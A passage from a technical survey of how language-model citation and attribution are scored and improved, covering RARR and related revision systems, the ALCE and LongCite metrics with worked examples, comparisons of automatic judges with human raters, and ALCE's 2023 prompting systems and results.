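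In the same experiment, human annotators had marked 176 of the 916 answers as free of unsupported content, but the repair system still edited 83.5% of them. About 60% of the claims it flagged were ones the annotators had not marked as unsupported. RARR appears far better at leaving well-attributed passages alone, but this test was harder because the detector had already wrongly flagged all 176 answers.

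Measuring how much text survives can miss a change in meaning. In one case, the system replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the source about its menu, and this was scored as retained content. Human raters judging intent, as in RARR, would probably have caught it.

### Better evidence or better editing

To test whether RARR's weakness lies in its searches, Yan and colleagues compared it with FIDES, the 2025 system that searches with single facts instead of questions. They ran both systems with GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, using 150 questions from each of six datasets. They kept RARR's automatic attribution score and added a precision score, the share of retrieved evidence that supports at least one sentence. Their main measure is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

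With GPT-3.5-turbo on NQ, editing raised FIDES's attribution score from 66.5 to 68.1 and RARR's from 50.8 to 55.6, so most of FIDES's advantage comes from the evidence it finds rather than its editing. With Llama 3, the scores after editing were close, at 64.5 for FIDES and 63.3 for RARR. With Gemini on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, RARR scored higher after editing, at 65.6 to FIDES's 58.7. FIDES had the better headline figure there only because less of its evidence was useless.

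Luyu Gao and colleagues also saw a high starting score followed by small gains when they searched with sentences. The peach problem may therefore have contributed to the lead, along with fuller coverage.

Editing sometimes made answers worse. Yan and colleagues report "abnormal" editing at rates from 20% with Llama 3 to 43.75% with GPT-3.5-turbo, where "abnormal" appears to mean that editing lowered a score. They did not measure preservation, or how much of the original answers survived. Huang argues that any evaluation of revision should report both the claims that gained support and the supported content that survived.

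### Counting repairs and damage

A more direct approach is to count how many errors a revision fixes and how many correct statements it spoils. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about company finances in *When Self-Verification Hurts*. They listed the facts that each answer had to state correctly and used Claude Sonnet 5 to check for them before and after revision. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Small-24B wrote the answers and revisions.

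Suppose a share *m* of the required facts is missing or wrong in the draft. If revision recovers a fraction *f* of those and damages a fraction *d* of the rest, the expected gain is

```
G(m) = m × f − (1 − m) × d
```

Revision is worthwhile, meaning it recovers at least as many facts as it damages, when *m* is at least *d* / (*f* + *d*). Here *m* is the share of required facts that are missing or wrong, *f* is the share of those that revision recovers, and *d* is the share of correct facts it damages. An adapted version of RARR recovered 13.8% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 2.4% of the correct ones. At those average rates, revision is worthwhile once about 15% of the required facts are missing or wrong. Telling the model to check its answer against the evidence and revise it recovered 8.1% and damaged 6.7%, which raises the threshold to about 45%.

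RARR's cautious editing therefore works as its designers intended, although it left six in seven of the missing or wrong facts unrepaired. This may be partly because RARR checks only claims in the draft, so it cannot detect omissions. The adapted version also received its evidence directly, so it avoided the search errors behind cases like MeTV.

Guo and colleagues' own system, CAR, estimates whether a draft is worth revising, then picks one kind of check and limits what the edit may change. It recovered 14.6% and damaged 2.1%, only slightly better than RARR. Its advantage in efficiency was larger, as it averaged 1.54 model calls per question against RARR's 3.58 and used 35% fewer tokens.

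*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) edits more boldly. It splits an answer into single claims, identifies which evidence supports or contradicts each one, and gives a model all the evidence against the false claims at once. The researchers tested it with Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.3 70B, Granite 4.0 and gpt-oss-120b, and measured factual precision, the share of claims that outside evidence supports. On a set of everyday explanations, precision rose from 0.78 to 0.97 with Llama and from 0.62 to 0.84 with gpt-oss. However, the same tool identifies the claims to fix and scores the results, which probably inflates the scores.

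Results were less encouraging in a human check of 30 answers, where FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. The answers averaged 2.3 wrong and 4.4 correct claims, so FactCorrector fixed about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 correct claims per answer, although some of the lost claims may have been dropped rather than made false.

### Longer texts

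Luyu Gao and colleagues warn that RARR is not ready to edit long documents, since the examples in its prompts are all short passages. This warning doesn't apply to long sources, because the language model is given only short snippets of them.

Research on revising long reports suggests the warning was justified. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five deep research agents, which search the web at length and write cited reports, to revise their own work after feedback. The agents included OpenAI's, based on o4-mini, and Perplexity's Sonar. Language models graded the reports for coverage of the topic, support for the cited claims and presentation. The agents made over 90% of the requested changes but damaged 16% to 28% of the content they had previously covered. On one set of questions, even a request about formatting reduced the share of the OpenAI agent's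 cited claims that were supported, from 63.6% to 43.7%. Neither more careful prompts nor a separate agent for revision solved the problem.

These agents were responding to users' requests rather than to new evidence, so this is not a direct test of RARR. But RARR's editor also returns a new version of the whole text with each edit, and it could lose material from a long report in the same way. Its 50-character limit would reject an edit that dropped a paragraph, but also any correction that required rewriting one.

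## How ALCE scores citations

In ALCE, each numbered citation belongs to a single statement, so an automatic scorer can check every statement and every citation. RARR instead lists its sources for a whole passage.

ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as a statement, or each item if the answer is a list. A statement can cite up to three passages. Tianyu Gao and colleagues expect every statement to have a citation. They acknowledge that a sentence such as "I'm happy to help" doesn't need one, but they found few such sentences in the answers.

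### Recall and precision

The scorer uses an entailment model, written here as φ(premise, hypothesis), which is 1 if the first implies the second and 0 if it does not. Let *C* be the set of passages that a statement *s* cites. The citation recall of the statement is

```
recall(s) = 1   if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C, s) = 1
            0   otherwise
```

The model takes a statement's cited passages together as one premise. An answer's citation recall is the share of its statements that are fully supported by their cited passages.

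Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to the statement they follow. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it meets both of these conditions:

```
(a)  φ(c, s) = 0              c does not support s by itself
(b)  φ(C without c, s) = 1    the other citations support s without c
```

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0. Without the recall requirement, citations would pass even when all the passages together do not support the statement. Removing one passage will not normally leave a set that does, so condition (b) would not be met for any of the citations.

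If two citations each support the statement on their own, both score 1. Tianyu Gao and colleagues chose this rule because human writers often cite several sources for one claim, and readers may want more than one source for something like medical advice.

### A worked example

Suppose a model writes this answer about Tower Bridge, citing five invented passages:

| Statement | What the cited passages contain |
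|---|---|
| Tower Bridge crosses the Thames [1][2]. | [1] gives this fact. [2] explains how the bridge lifts. |
| Construction of Tower Bridge began in 1886, and the bridge opened in 1894 [3][4]. | [3] gives only the first date, [4] only the second. |
| Horace Jones was the architect of Tower Bridge, and John Wolfe Barry was its engineer [5]. | [5] names Jones but not Barry. |

The cited passages support the first two statements but not the third, so citation recall is 2/3.

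Passage [1] gets a precision score of 1 because it supports its statement on its own. Passage [2] does not, and [1] is enough without it, so [2] is irrelevant and scores 0. Neither [3] nor [4] supports the second statement on its own, but removing either one leaves a date without support, so both score 1. Passage [5] scores 0 because its statement has a recall of 0. Three of the five citations score 1, so precision is 3/5.

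ALCE reports the two scores separately. Many later benchmarks combine them into citation F1, their harmonic mean, which here is 12/19, or about 0.63.

### Why citation scores are not enough

A system can get near-perfect citation scores by copying a retrieved passage and citing it. Tianyu Gao and colleagues tested this on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, using either the whole top retrieved passage or only its first two sentences as the answer.

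To catch such cases, ALCE also scores fluency and correctness. Its fluency measure, MAUVE, compares a collection of machine-written answers with human-written ones. For ASQA, correctness is the share of the expected short answers that appear word for word in the response.

| Answer | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with five passages | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 |
| Top passage | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 |
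| First two sentences of top passage | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 |

Each shortcut does badly on only one of the two extra measures. The two-sentence answer reads well but leaves out most of what the question asks for. The whole passage loses only about five points of correctness but gets a low fluency score because it is much longer than a typical human answer. The fluency score is the weaker safeguard, since the researchers warn that MAUVE is sensitive to length and can give unstable results.

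Correctness is harder to score on ELI5, a set of questions from Reddit that call for explanations. A language model extracts three claims from a reference answer, and the entailment model checks whether the response implies them. Of 120 extracted claims, 112 were relevant and faithful to the reference. The entailment model's verdicts matched the researchers' in 80% of 120 checks. Despite these errors, checking claims works better than ROUGE-L, a common measure of shared wording. ROUGE-L gave the copied top passage 19.1 and ChatGPT 20.6, while checking claims gave them 3.0 and 12.0.

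### The human check

To test the citation scores, Tianyu Gao and colleagues hired workers through Surge AI to judge answers to randomly chosen questions from ASQA and ELI5. The answers came from ChatGPT, ChatGPT with a selection step called RERANK, and Vicuna-13B, a small open model. For recall, a worker saw a statement with all its cited passages and decided whether the passages fully supported it. For precision, the worker saw one citation at a time and chose between full, partial and no support.

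ALCE agreed with the workers on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. Some agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

The errors largely cancelled out in the scores for whole systems. On ASQA, ALCE gave Vicuna-13B a recall of 50.3 and the workers gave it 51.6. ALCE was less reliable on single citations. The workers agreed with only 66.1% of its judgments that a citation was irrelevant.

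### The blind spot for partial support

Tianyu Gao and colleagues attribute many of these false alarms to the entailment model, which cannot detect partial support. Suppose the second statement about Tower Bridge also cited a passage [6] that gives only the opening date. ALCE would mark [6] as irrelevant because [6] does not support the whole statement by itself, and [3] and [4] support it without [6]. A worker would choose "partial support", which counts as precise in the human scores. The researchers tried using ChatGPT to detect partial support, but it did poorly.

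The third statement's citation supports half of it, but ALCE gives the statement the same recall as one with no basis in any source, and gives the citation 0 for precision. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) object to scoring a partly supportive citation this low when no better source is available, because the citation still helps a reader check the claim.

### When the scorer also picks the answer

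RERANK has the model write four answers to each question, then keeps the one with the highest citation recall according to ALCE's own scorer. Human evaluators checked both the selected answers and ordinary ones, so their ratings show how much of the improvement was real.

| Questions | Recall judged by | Without RERANK | With RERANK | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | ALCE | 75.3 | 83.9 | 8.6 |
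| ASQA | Workers | 74.7 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| ELI5 | ALCE | 52.8 | 63.0 | 10.2 |
| ELI5 | Workers | 50.8 | 59.7 | 8.9 |

The answers did improve, but on ASQA the workers saw only about half the gain that ALCE reported. Choosing by score favours both well-supported answers and answers that the scorer overrates. If all four answers were equally well supported, the scorer's mistakes would decide which one was chosen, and the average score would rise without any real improvement.

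The precision scores fit this explanation. They weren't used directly to select answers, and on ASQA they rose by 6.4 points by ALCE's measure and 5.3 by the workers', a much smaller discrepancy. The sample was small, so the exact size of the inflation is uncertain. Picking one answer out of four also optimises for the score only mildly compared with training a model on it.

### LongCite's changes to the rules

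*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) adapted ALCE's scoring for answers about long documents. It replaced the entailment model with GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge, which allowed credit for partial support. A statement's recall is 1 if its citations fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they do not support it at all. A citation counts as precise if it supports at least part of the statement, even when the citations together do not fully support it.

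They also stopped penalising every sentence without a citation. An uncited sentence gets a recall of 1 if GPT-4o classifies it as an introduction, a transition, a summary of earlier sentences or an inference from them, and 0 otherwise.

These changes can make a large difference. Suppose the Tower Bridge answer ends with the uncited sentence "In summary, Tower Bridge is a nineteenth-century crossing of the Thames."

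| | ALCE | LongCite |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.50 | (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.875 |
| Precision | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

The answer and its sources are the same in both columns, so there is little value in comparing one benchmark's F1 scores with the other's.

The rule about uncited sentences lets an answer raise its recall by including more of them. Xu and colleagues suggest that this inflates the scores of long answers, and their own measure leaves such sentences out. On that measure, GPT-4o scored 0.898 and LongCite-8B, a smaller model that Zhang and colleagues trained to cite, scored 0.559. Under LongCite's rules, LongCite-8B had scored higher than GPT-4o. One test used ten retrieved passages per question and the other used long documents, so the scoring rule may explain only part of the reversal.

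LongCite's last addition is citation length, the average number of tokens in a cited snippet. Without it, a model could score well by citing the entire document after every statement. But length is reported separately from the F1 score and does not affect it, and a long snippet counts as precise if any part of it is relevant. Models that cite longer snippets therefore still have an advantage, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their results on government reports.

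To check GPT-4o as the new judge, they labelled 1,064 statements and 909 citations by hand. GPT-4o's kappa with these labels was 0.593 for recall and 0.655 for precision. The recall figure counts partial support as no support, to match ALCE. On the same answers, ALCE's scorer had a kappa of only 0.247 for recall and 0.146 for precision. It also ranked two of the three models in the opposite order from the human labels, while GPT-4o's ranking matched them.

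The comparison overstates how much better GPT-4o judges citations than ALCE's scorer does, because the people labelling the answers followed LongCite's rules. ALCE's scorer was bound to disagree with them about partly supportive citations. GPT-4o also made mistakes, mostly by being too strict. It gave the best model an F1 of 67.4, against 82.6 from the human labels, partly because snippets cut from a long document often contain "he" or "our method" without the text that explains what it refers to.

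### Do automatic judges agree with people?

Later work has not settled on one way to score citations. Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 evaluation metrics in the papers they surveyed. For long research reports, however, the standard method is now to score citations with a language model, and several studies have compared such scores with human judgments.

The largest comparison comes from TREC, a series of evaluations for search systems. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, collected answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. GPT-4o and a human assessor each read a sentence paired with the first passage it cited, and labelled the support as full, partial or absent. They chose the same label for 56% of the 6,742 pairs. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors.

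On another 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The assessors may have just followed GPT-4o's suggestion, so the higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the labels were more accurate.

As with ALCE, the scores were more reliable for whole systems than for single citations. GPT-4o's ranking of the systems correlated with the human ranking at above 0.79 (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings).

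The human labels contained errors too. Thakur and colleagues had another person, who had seen neither label, judge 537 of the disputed pairs. On the pairs that the assessors had labelled without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Some assessors had missed relevant text in the middle of a passage. Others had apparently relied on what they already knew. For example, one marked a claim about Taylor Swift and Harry Styles as fully supported by a passage that did not contain it. The 56% figure therefore probably understates GPT-4o's accuracy, but one extra person's judgments aren't enough to establish by how much.

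Expert readers also disagreed with an automatic judge fairly often. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to assess research reports, mostly on computer science, that Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored. At first the experts chose which claims to check, so they and the model often judged different ones. When both judged the same claims, they agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on individual citations. Gemini was usually more lenient than the experts.

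The experts' judgments matched Gemini's less often on subjects they knew better. When they compared the citation recall of reports on questions near their own field, they matched in 63.3% of 60 comparisons. On questions they had written themselves, about topics they knew intimately, they matched in 53.3% of 75. Both samples are small. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature expect more support for a claim.

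Agreement was closer in four smaller checks. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used LongCite's rules with an open model as the judge. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether verbatim quotes supported clinical claims. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) covered citations in Chinese legal reports, and *InsightRAG* (2026) covered machine-written surveys of scientific papers.

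| Study | Human sample | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, recall | 200 statements | 82.5% | 0.640 |
| *Verifiable by Construction*, first annotator | 70 claims with quotes | 91.4% | 0.858 |
| *Verifiable by Construction*, second annotator | the same 70 | 88.6% | 0.810 |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | sampled judgments | – | 0.820 |
| *InsightRAG* | 24 claims with citations | 83.3% | 0.655 |

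The clinical result is the strongest because the two annotators agreed with each other (kappa 0.853) no better than the first annotator agreed with the judge. The task was also easier than most because a short quote contains little text to search. The legal figure includes judgments about whether the cited law or case exists, which is probably easier to determine than whether it supports a claim.

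Longer sources seem to make the judge less reliable. The kappa for recall fell from 0.711 for snippets of one or two sentences to 0.556 for snippets of 16 or 32, although Wang and colleagues describe their judge as stable across snippet sizes and the percentages vary little.

Automatic judges err in different directions. In *InsightRAG*, the judge was more lenient than the human in all four disagreements. In the clinical study, the judge was stricter than the annotators in every disagreement, and GPT-4o also tended to be stricter in LongCite. A correction that works for one judge on one kind of text could therefore make another judge's scores less accurate.

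Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, examined these biases in eight language models. They built a long report on 25 topics and planted factual errors and misleading sources in it. For example, they described the Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a textbook that defines it as infinite. Only 18.4% of the report's 624 claim-citation pairs had factual support.

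The judges' kappas with the human-reviewed labels for factual support ranged from 0.580 to 0.701. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first, but its lead in F1 was within the margin of error, and it cost about 50 times as much per decision as the cheapest judge. Among judges with similar F1 scores, some accepted more bad citations and others rejected more good ones. A lenient judge would be more harmful for training, because it would reward a model for citing sources that do not support its claims. Some judges' scores may be inflated, because two of the eight judges were on the six-model panel that proposed the labels before a person reviewed them.

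All of these studies test how well a judge detects support. Xu and colleagues asked people to rate the quality of citations more broadly, on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters saw every retrieved passage, including those the answer had not cited, and considered whether a source was credible or redundant. For example, a science-fiction script might support a statement about inertia, but a physics book would be a better source.

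Across 1,000 answers, ALCE's citation recall had a correlation of only 0.223 with these ratings. LongCite's recall had a correlation of 0.526, but its F1 score had one of only 0.118, because its precision score was unrelated to the ratings. Xu and colleagues' own measure had a correlation of 0.668, though it had the advantage of following the same guidelines as the raters and being tuned on 200 other answers that those raters had scored. The low figures for ALCE and LongCite show that support accounts for only part of what these raters valued in a citation, but not that their scorers misjudge support.

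## How ALCE's systems cite while writing, and how well

Once they had a scorer, Tianyu Gao and colleagues compared seven ways of getting a language model to cite its sources. Each one adds prompts, searches or selection steps to an existing model, usually a version of ChatGPT from early 2023, without training it further.

### The questions and the passages

ALCE takes its questions from three existing datasets whose answers usually have to draw on several sources.

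The questions in ASQA are ambiguous, so the right answer depends on how the reader interprets them. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?", which has two answers because a revolution changed the ruler that year. A good response gives both and explains why there are two.

The answers to QAMPARI's questions are lists, such as the films with Gong Li in the cast. A question has 13 correct answers on average, but ALCE gives full marks for recall to any response with at least five of them, since people often want only a few examples.

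ELI5's questions, such as how student loans affect getting a mortgage, are the most open-ended. Its human answers average 131 words, about twice as long as ASQA's.

Tianyu Gao and colleagues report drawing 1,000 questions from each dataset's development set, but ASQA's has only 948.

For ASQA and QAMPARI, the systems search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. For ELI5, they search 899 million passages from Sphere, a filtered web crawl, with Reddit's pages removed. The researchers chose short passages because people can check them more easily than the whole web pages that Bing Chat cited, and because more of them fit into the context. GTR, a dense retriever, finds the top 100 Wikipedia passages for each question, and BM25 does the same for Sphere.

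Tianyu Gao and colleagues released these search results with their code, so other researchers don't have to search Sphere themselves, which the instructions call "extremely expensive and time-consuming". In their survey, Schreieder and colleagues found nine studies that reused ALCE as a benchmark. They found reuse of only one other benchmark, in two studies.

### A VANILLA prompt and its answer

VANILLA is the simplest system. Its prompt has four parts, in this order:

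1. An instruction to write an accurate, concise answer using only the search results, some of which may be irrelevant. Each sentence must cite between one and three passages, and if several support it, only "a minimum sufficient subset".
2. Two worked examples.
3. The top five passages, each with a number and a title.
4. The question, followed by a cue for the model to start its answer.

One ELI5 question asks why raw cookie dough carries a risk of salmonella when a product like Cookie Dough Bites is fine. The answer has four sentences, paraphrased here:

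| Sentence | Cites | What the cited passages contain |
|---|---|---|
| People should avoid raw cookie dough because of salmonella. | [1][2] | [1] describes this risk. [2] reports an official warning about raw flour instead. |
| Raw flour can also cause food poisoning. | [2] | [2] supports this. |
| The egg is usually pasteurized and unlikely to make anyone ill, but other ingredients could carry pathogens. | [4][5] | [5] supports both parts, [4] only the second. |
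| Cookie Dough Bites are safe because they contain pasteurized egg and heat-treated flour. | [2][3] | Neither mentions the product or heat-treated flour. [3] is about homemade dough with pasteurized eggs. |

Only the last sentence answers the question, and its sources do not support it. It also disagrees with the reference answer, which says the product contains no eggs. None of the five passages mentions Cookie Dough Bites. The instruction tells the model to cite something in every sentence, but not what to do when the search results lack the answer.

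The third sentence shows a drawback of short passages. Passage [5] starts mid-sentence, with the words "is usually pasteurized", so a reader cannot tell which kind of egg or dough the article was describing. If it was describing the egg in all cookie dough, the third sentence undermines the first.

Changing the prompt has a modest effect. For ChatGPT on ASQA, shortening the instruction to one sentence lowered citation recall from 73.6 to 69.6, and leaving out the worked examples lowered it to 69.3. Training a model to follow instructions has a much larger effect. LLaMA-13B, which lacks this training, had a citation recall of 10.6, while Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B that has it, reached 51.1. The original LLaMA models could copy facts from the passages but often cited the wrong passage or none.

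### The 2023 results

The table gives correctness followed by citation recall for each ChatGPT system. INTERACT uses summaries on ASQA and snippets on the other two datasets.

| System | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VANILLA, 5 passages | 40.4 / 73.6 | 20.8 / 20.5 | 12.0 / 51.1 |
| SUMM, 10 passages | 43.3 / 68.9 | 23.6 / 23.6 | 12.5 / 51.5 |
| SNIPPET, 10 passages | 41.4 / 65.3 | 24.5 / 22.9 | 14.3 / 50.4 |
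| INTERACT | 39.1 / 73.4 | 21.9 / 21.9 | 13.3 / 47.8 |
| INLINESEARCH | 32.4 / 58.3 | 17.2 / 14.9 | 13.4 / 45.6 |
| VANILLA with RERANK | 40.2 / 84.8 | 22.8 / 21.2 | 11.4 / 69.3 |
| CLOSEDBOOK with POSTCITE | 38.3 / 26.7 | 32.9 / 10.0 | 18.6 / 15.5 |

With VANILLA, about a quarter of ChatGPT's statements on ASQA, half on ELI5 and four-fifths on QAMPARI lacked full support. The share is highest on QAMPARI partly because each item in a list counts as a statement. Only 20.8% of the items ChatGPT listed were correct, and a wrong item is unlikely to have a passage that supports it.

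Given the same five passages, GPT-4 was slightly more correct than ChatGPT on all three datasets. Its citation recall was higher on QAMPARI, at 25.9, but lower on ASQA (68.5) and ELI5 (44.0).

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, though *FineRef* (2026) still lists them as baselines. By 2025, much smaller open models could do about as well on ASQA. In *VeriCite*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested VANILLA on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which had citation F1 scores of 69 to 78, compared with ChatGPT's 73. On ELI5, the same models scored 31 to 43, below ChatGPT's 50.5. Models trained to cite have since passed ChatGPT on both datasets.

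### Making room for more passages

ChatGPT's context window of about 4,000 tokens had room for only five full passages, and on ASQA those contained 56.8% of the expected answers. SUMM and SNIPPET shorten the passages so that ten fit. ChatGPT first receives each passage separately, along with the question, and either writes a summary of up to 50 words (SUMM) or copies out a useful span of text (SNIPPET). It can also label a passage irrelevant, which removes it. On ASQA, the shortened passages were about a sixth of their original length.

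Correctness rose on all three datasets. On ASQA, however, citation recall fell by 4.7 points with SUMM and 8.3 with SNIPPET, and citation precision fell from 72.5 to 61.8 and 57.4, respectively. Tianyu Gao and colleagues attribute this to detail lost in shortening. On QAMPARI, citation recall rose, possibly because a list item depends on one short fact that shortening preserves.

Later tests do not show the same trade-off. Qian and colleagues gave every system five passages, so shortening the passages did not make room for more of them. Averaged over four datasets, VANILLA had the best citation F1 of the three with all five models, and SUMM and SNIPPET never beat it on correctness by more than a hundredth of a point. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found the reverse of the 2023 pattern on ASQA. With Llama 3 8B, SUMM raised citation F1 from 57.9 to 68.1 but cut correctness from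 38.6 to 23.5.

Qian and colleagues tested the same Llama model and found that SUMM lowered citation F1 by four points and barely changed correctness. One likely reason for the conflict is that Yu and colleagues describe SUMM as merging the top passages into a single overview, whereas ALCE summarizes each passage separately. Results for "SUMM" in different papers may therefore come from different procedures.

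A summary can also support a statement that the original passage does not, so it matters which of the two a citation points to. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured the difference on ASQA, using Qwen2.5-7B to write the answers and another model trained to write the summaries. Citation precision was 0.86 when the scorer compared statements with the summaries, but 0.12 when it compared them with the original text. When the system selected whole sentences instead of summarizing, precision was 0.49 either way.

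The figure of 0.12 is uncertain because Mody traced each summary to its source by looking for a single sentence that implied it, so an accurate summary that combined facts from several sentences could fail. But readers who follow a citation need to find support in the original, and a score against the summary doesn't measure whether they will.

**INTERACT** lets the model return to the original text. At each step, the model can open up to three full passages, write a statement, or stop. The full passages leave the context after the next step. ChatGPT tended to keep opening passages, so the researchers made it write something after each time it did so.

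On ASQA, INTERACT brought SUMM's citation recall back up to 73.4, close to VANILLA's. But correctness fell from 43.3 to 39.1, below VANILLA's. The answers also shrank from about 50 words to 34, leaving less room for the several answers an ASQA question expects. On the other two datasets, INTERACT lowered both correctness and citation recall. Tianyu Gao and colleagues suspect that seeing the full passages adds little and that the models of the time were poor at working in such steps.

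### Searching during the answer

INLINESEARCH was meant to find a suitable passage for each statement, instead of relying on whatever the original question retrieved. The model's searches still cover only the 100 passages already found for that question, because a query such as "Treaty of Paris" may leave out what the question was about, and a search of all of Wikipedia could then return irrelevant passages.

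It had lower citation recall than VANILLA on every dataset, by 15 points on ASQA. After reading some of the outputs, Tianyu Gao and colleagues concluded that it is hard to ask a detailed question before seeing any passages. They suggest giving the model more background first, or encouraging more detailed and varied queries. Another possible cause is that the model is shown only one passage at a time, so it has little chance to combine two sources in a statement.

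The effect on correctness was mixed. INLINESEARCH did worse than VANILLA on ASQA and QAMPARI but slightly better on ELI5. (The paper's text says that VANILLA was more correct on ELI5, which does not match its table.)

### Choosing from four answers

RERANK, which keeps the best-cited of four answers, raised ChatGPT's citation recall by 11 points on ASQA and 18 on ELI5 with little change in correctness. However, the human check in the previous section showed that part of the gain on ASQA came from errors in the scorer.

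Some weaker models gained more. On ASQA, Vicuna-13B rose from 51.1 to 71.9, and Oasst-33B, another open model, from 36.2 to 66.7. ChatGPT gained less than a point on QAMPARI. RERANK can only choose among answers the model has already written, so it helps more when the model sometimes cites well than when all four answers are poor.

### Adding citations to a finished answer

CLOSEDBOOK gives ChatGPT the question and an instruction but no passages. POSTCITE then takes each statement in the answer, uses GTR to find the most similar of the 100 passages retrieved for the question, and cites that passage.

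Without any passages (CLOSEDBOOK), ChatGPT was almost as correct on ASQA as with five (VANILLA), and more correct on QAMPARI and ELI5. Longer lists explain much of the difference on QAMPARI. CLOSEDBOOK listed 17 items on average and VANILLA listed five, so CLOSEDBOOK had far more chances to reach the five correct items that earn full marks. A slightly smaller share of its items were correct. On ELI5, its answers were only a little longer (108 words against 92), so length is a less likely explanation. Tianyu Gao and colleagues found that irrelevant passages easily distracted the model and made its answers less correct.

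POSTCITE's citations were much worse, with a recall of 26.7 on ASQA compared with VANILLA's 73.6. The researchers read the outputs and found many correct sentences that did not resemble any retrieved passage, so POSTCITE had no good match to cite. POSTCITE also chooses passages by similarity, and a passage can closely resemble a sentence without supporting it. It attaches exactly one passage to each statement, so a sentence that needs two sources will not be fully supported.

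Another experiment suggests that the matching step was not the main problem. The researchers trained a small model, Fusion-in-Decoder, on ASQA, gave it five passages, and used POSTCITE to add citations to its answers. Citation recall was 58.1, more than double the figure for CLOSEDBOOK. On ELI5, which the small model had not trained on, recall was 39.3, compared with 15.5 for CLOSEDBOOK. POSTCITE therefore works much better on text that a model wrote from passages than on text it wrote from memory. But the small model is not a better system overall, because its answers were far less correct, scoring 28.4 on ASQA and 4.4 on ELI5.

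POSTCITE and RARR both start from a finished text, but POSTCITE runs no new searches and never edits, so its poor result isn't evidence against RARR. If a sentence gives a wrong date, POSTCITE leaves the date unchanged and still cites the closest-matching passage.

### How far retrieval limits the answer

A model that answers only from its passages can't give an answer that isn't in them. To measure this limit, Tianyu Gao and colleagues counted how many of the expected answers appeared in the retrieved text. They also tested ChatGPT with five "gold" passages, chosen from the top 100 to contain as many of the expected answers as all 100 did. Choosing these passages requires knowing the expected answers, so a system in real use couldn't do it.

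| | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answers in top 5 passages | 56.8 | 31.6 | 9.6 |
| Expected answers in top 100, or in 5 gold passages | 78.4 | 65.6 | 31.8 |
| Correctness with top 5 | 40.4 | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| Correctness with 5 gold | 48.9 | 37.0 | 21.3 |
| Citation recall with top 5 | 73.6 | 20.5 | 51.1 |
| Citation recall with 5 gold | 74.5 | 24.1 | 57.8 |

Better passages made the answers more correct on every dataset. But even with the gold passages, ChatGPT's correctness was only 56% to 67% of the maximum those passages allowed.

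With the top five passages, ChatGPT scores 12.0 for correctness on ELI5, above the supposed limit of 9.6. Unless errors by the entailment model explain the difference, ChatGPT must have added some information from its training. Retrieval therefore sets a strict limit only for models that take everything from the retrieved passages.

Tianyu Gao and colleagues call retrieval crucial to both correctness and citation quality, but their results with gold passages support the claim about correctness much more strongly. With those passages, citation recall rose by less than one point on ASQA and by 6.7 points on ELI5, where repeated runs with the same settings varied by about four points. More helpful passages need not improve citation quality, because a model can cite an unhelpful passage accurately.

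In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024) used ALCE's prompt with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and saw the same pattern on ASQA. Compared with the top five search results, gold passages raised correctness from 40.0 to 50.7 but left citation recall almost unchanged (66.0 and 65.2). But on Natural Questions, citation recall fell from 75.0 to 60.8 when they replaced half of the gold passages with other search results. They suggest that ASQA is less sensitive because several passages often support the same answer. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) tested both ways of citing on four datasets and concluded that attribution quality depended mainly on retrieval with both methods. The effect of better retrieval on citations thus seems to depend on the questions.

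### From five passages to twenty

To see whether a longer context would help, Tianyu Gao and colleagues gave more passages to GPT-4, which had a window of 8,000 tokens, and to a version of ChatGPT with 16,000. The results for ASQA were:

| Passages | ChatGPT-16K, correctness | ChatGPT-16K, citation recall | GPT-4, correctness | GPT-4, citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.1 | 76.2 | 41.3 | 68.5 |
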